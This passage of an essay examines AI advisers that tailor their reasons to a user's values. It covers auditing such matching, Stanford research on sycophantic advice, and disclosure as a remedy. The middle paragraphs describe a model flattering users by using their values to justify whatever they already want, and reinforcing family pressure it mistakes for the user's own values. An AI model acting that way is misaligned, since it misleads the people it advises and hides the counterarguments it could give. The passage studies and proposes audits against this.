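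An auditor could catch some of this by changing the facts, as with the matched salary. If a reply cites fairness to the staff as a reason, but the advice stays the same when the user adds that leaving would put five people out of work, fairness may not be affecting the advice. Keeping some audit questions secret would also help, as would having people read whole replies in addition to counting codes. A developer who uses the profile as a training target can no longer treat it as an independent check.

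Asking the user avoids guessing, and it can reveal a value that the original question left unstated. In a hypothetical example from Edelman and colleagues, a user asks about health, and the assistant learns that they want "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. But the wording of the assistant's question affects the answer. "What matters most to you?" frames the decision as an individual's, which is the assumption that Thévenot criticises, while "What do you owe your parents?" presupposes a debt. Some people also ask for advice because they don't know what matters most to them.

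With matching, the model also selects reasons to fit what it knows about the user. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving GPT-4o personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These users also reported higher well-being than those who got advice without personalisation, but advice had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. The experiment personalised the whole conversation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of matched reasons.

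A model can easily mistake what a user values. Edelman and colleagues note that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the motive is ambition or pressure from others. If the 34-year-old has always talked about family duty because their parents insist on it, a matched adviser would reinforce that pressure and call it the user's own value.

Matching becomes flattery when the model uses the person's values to justify whatever the person already wants to do. For example, it tells a user who values family and wants to leave that a higher salary is the best way to care for their parents, but tells another with the same values who wants to stay that nothing replaces being there. Either argument could be sincere, and a user who sees only one cannot tell that the model would have written the other. An auditor could test for flattery by keeping the stated values constant,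 changing only what the user seems to want, and checking whether the recommendation changes each time.

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues studied such sycophantic advice (Stanford University, 2026). Cheng worries that it will weaken people's ability to handle uncomfortable situations, since friction with others can be productive. The team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A matched adviser could similarly give the best objection that follows from the user's own values.

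Of the remedies, disclosing the default depends most directly on an audit, because a developer has to measure a default before describing it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested two versions of this idea with an AI that suggested text as people wrote. One version showed the AI's values, and the other compared them with the user's. This framing reduced reliance on the AI, but the effect varied with the user's background and the writing task. Less reliance isn't always better, because a user who distrusts a model may ignore good advice as well as bad.

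Other evidence suggests that a warning may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after researchers warned people about the bias. Krügel and colleagues concluded in 2023 that transparency was insufficient, but they had told people only that the adviser was a chatbot, not which reasons it favoured.

For everyday advice, a disclosure that offers the missing reasons is probably the safest place to start. If a model says "I rarely bring up obligations to relatives unless you do", users can tell what to ask for. A statistic such as "This model's prudential share is 12 points above forum advice" would mean nothing to most people. Offering the missing reasons also lets the model give a one-sided answer when the situation calls for one, and doesn't require guessing anyone's values. But users have to take up the offer, and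 those who have stopped thinking about family obligations may be the least likely to.
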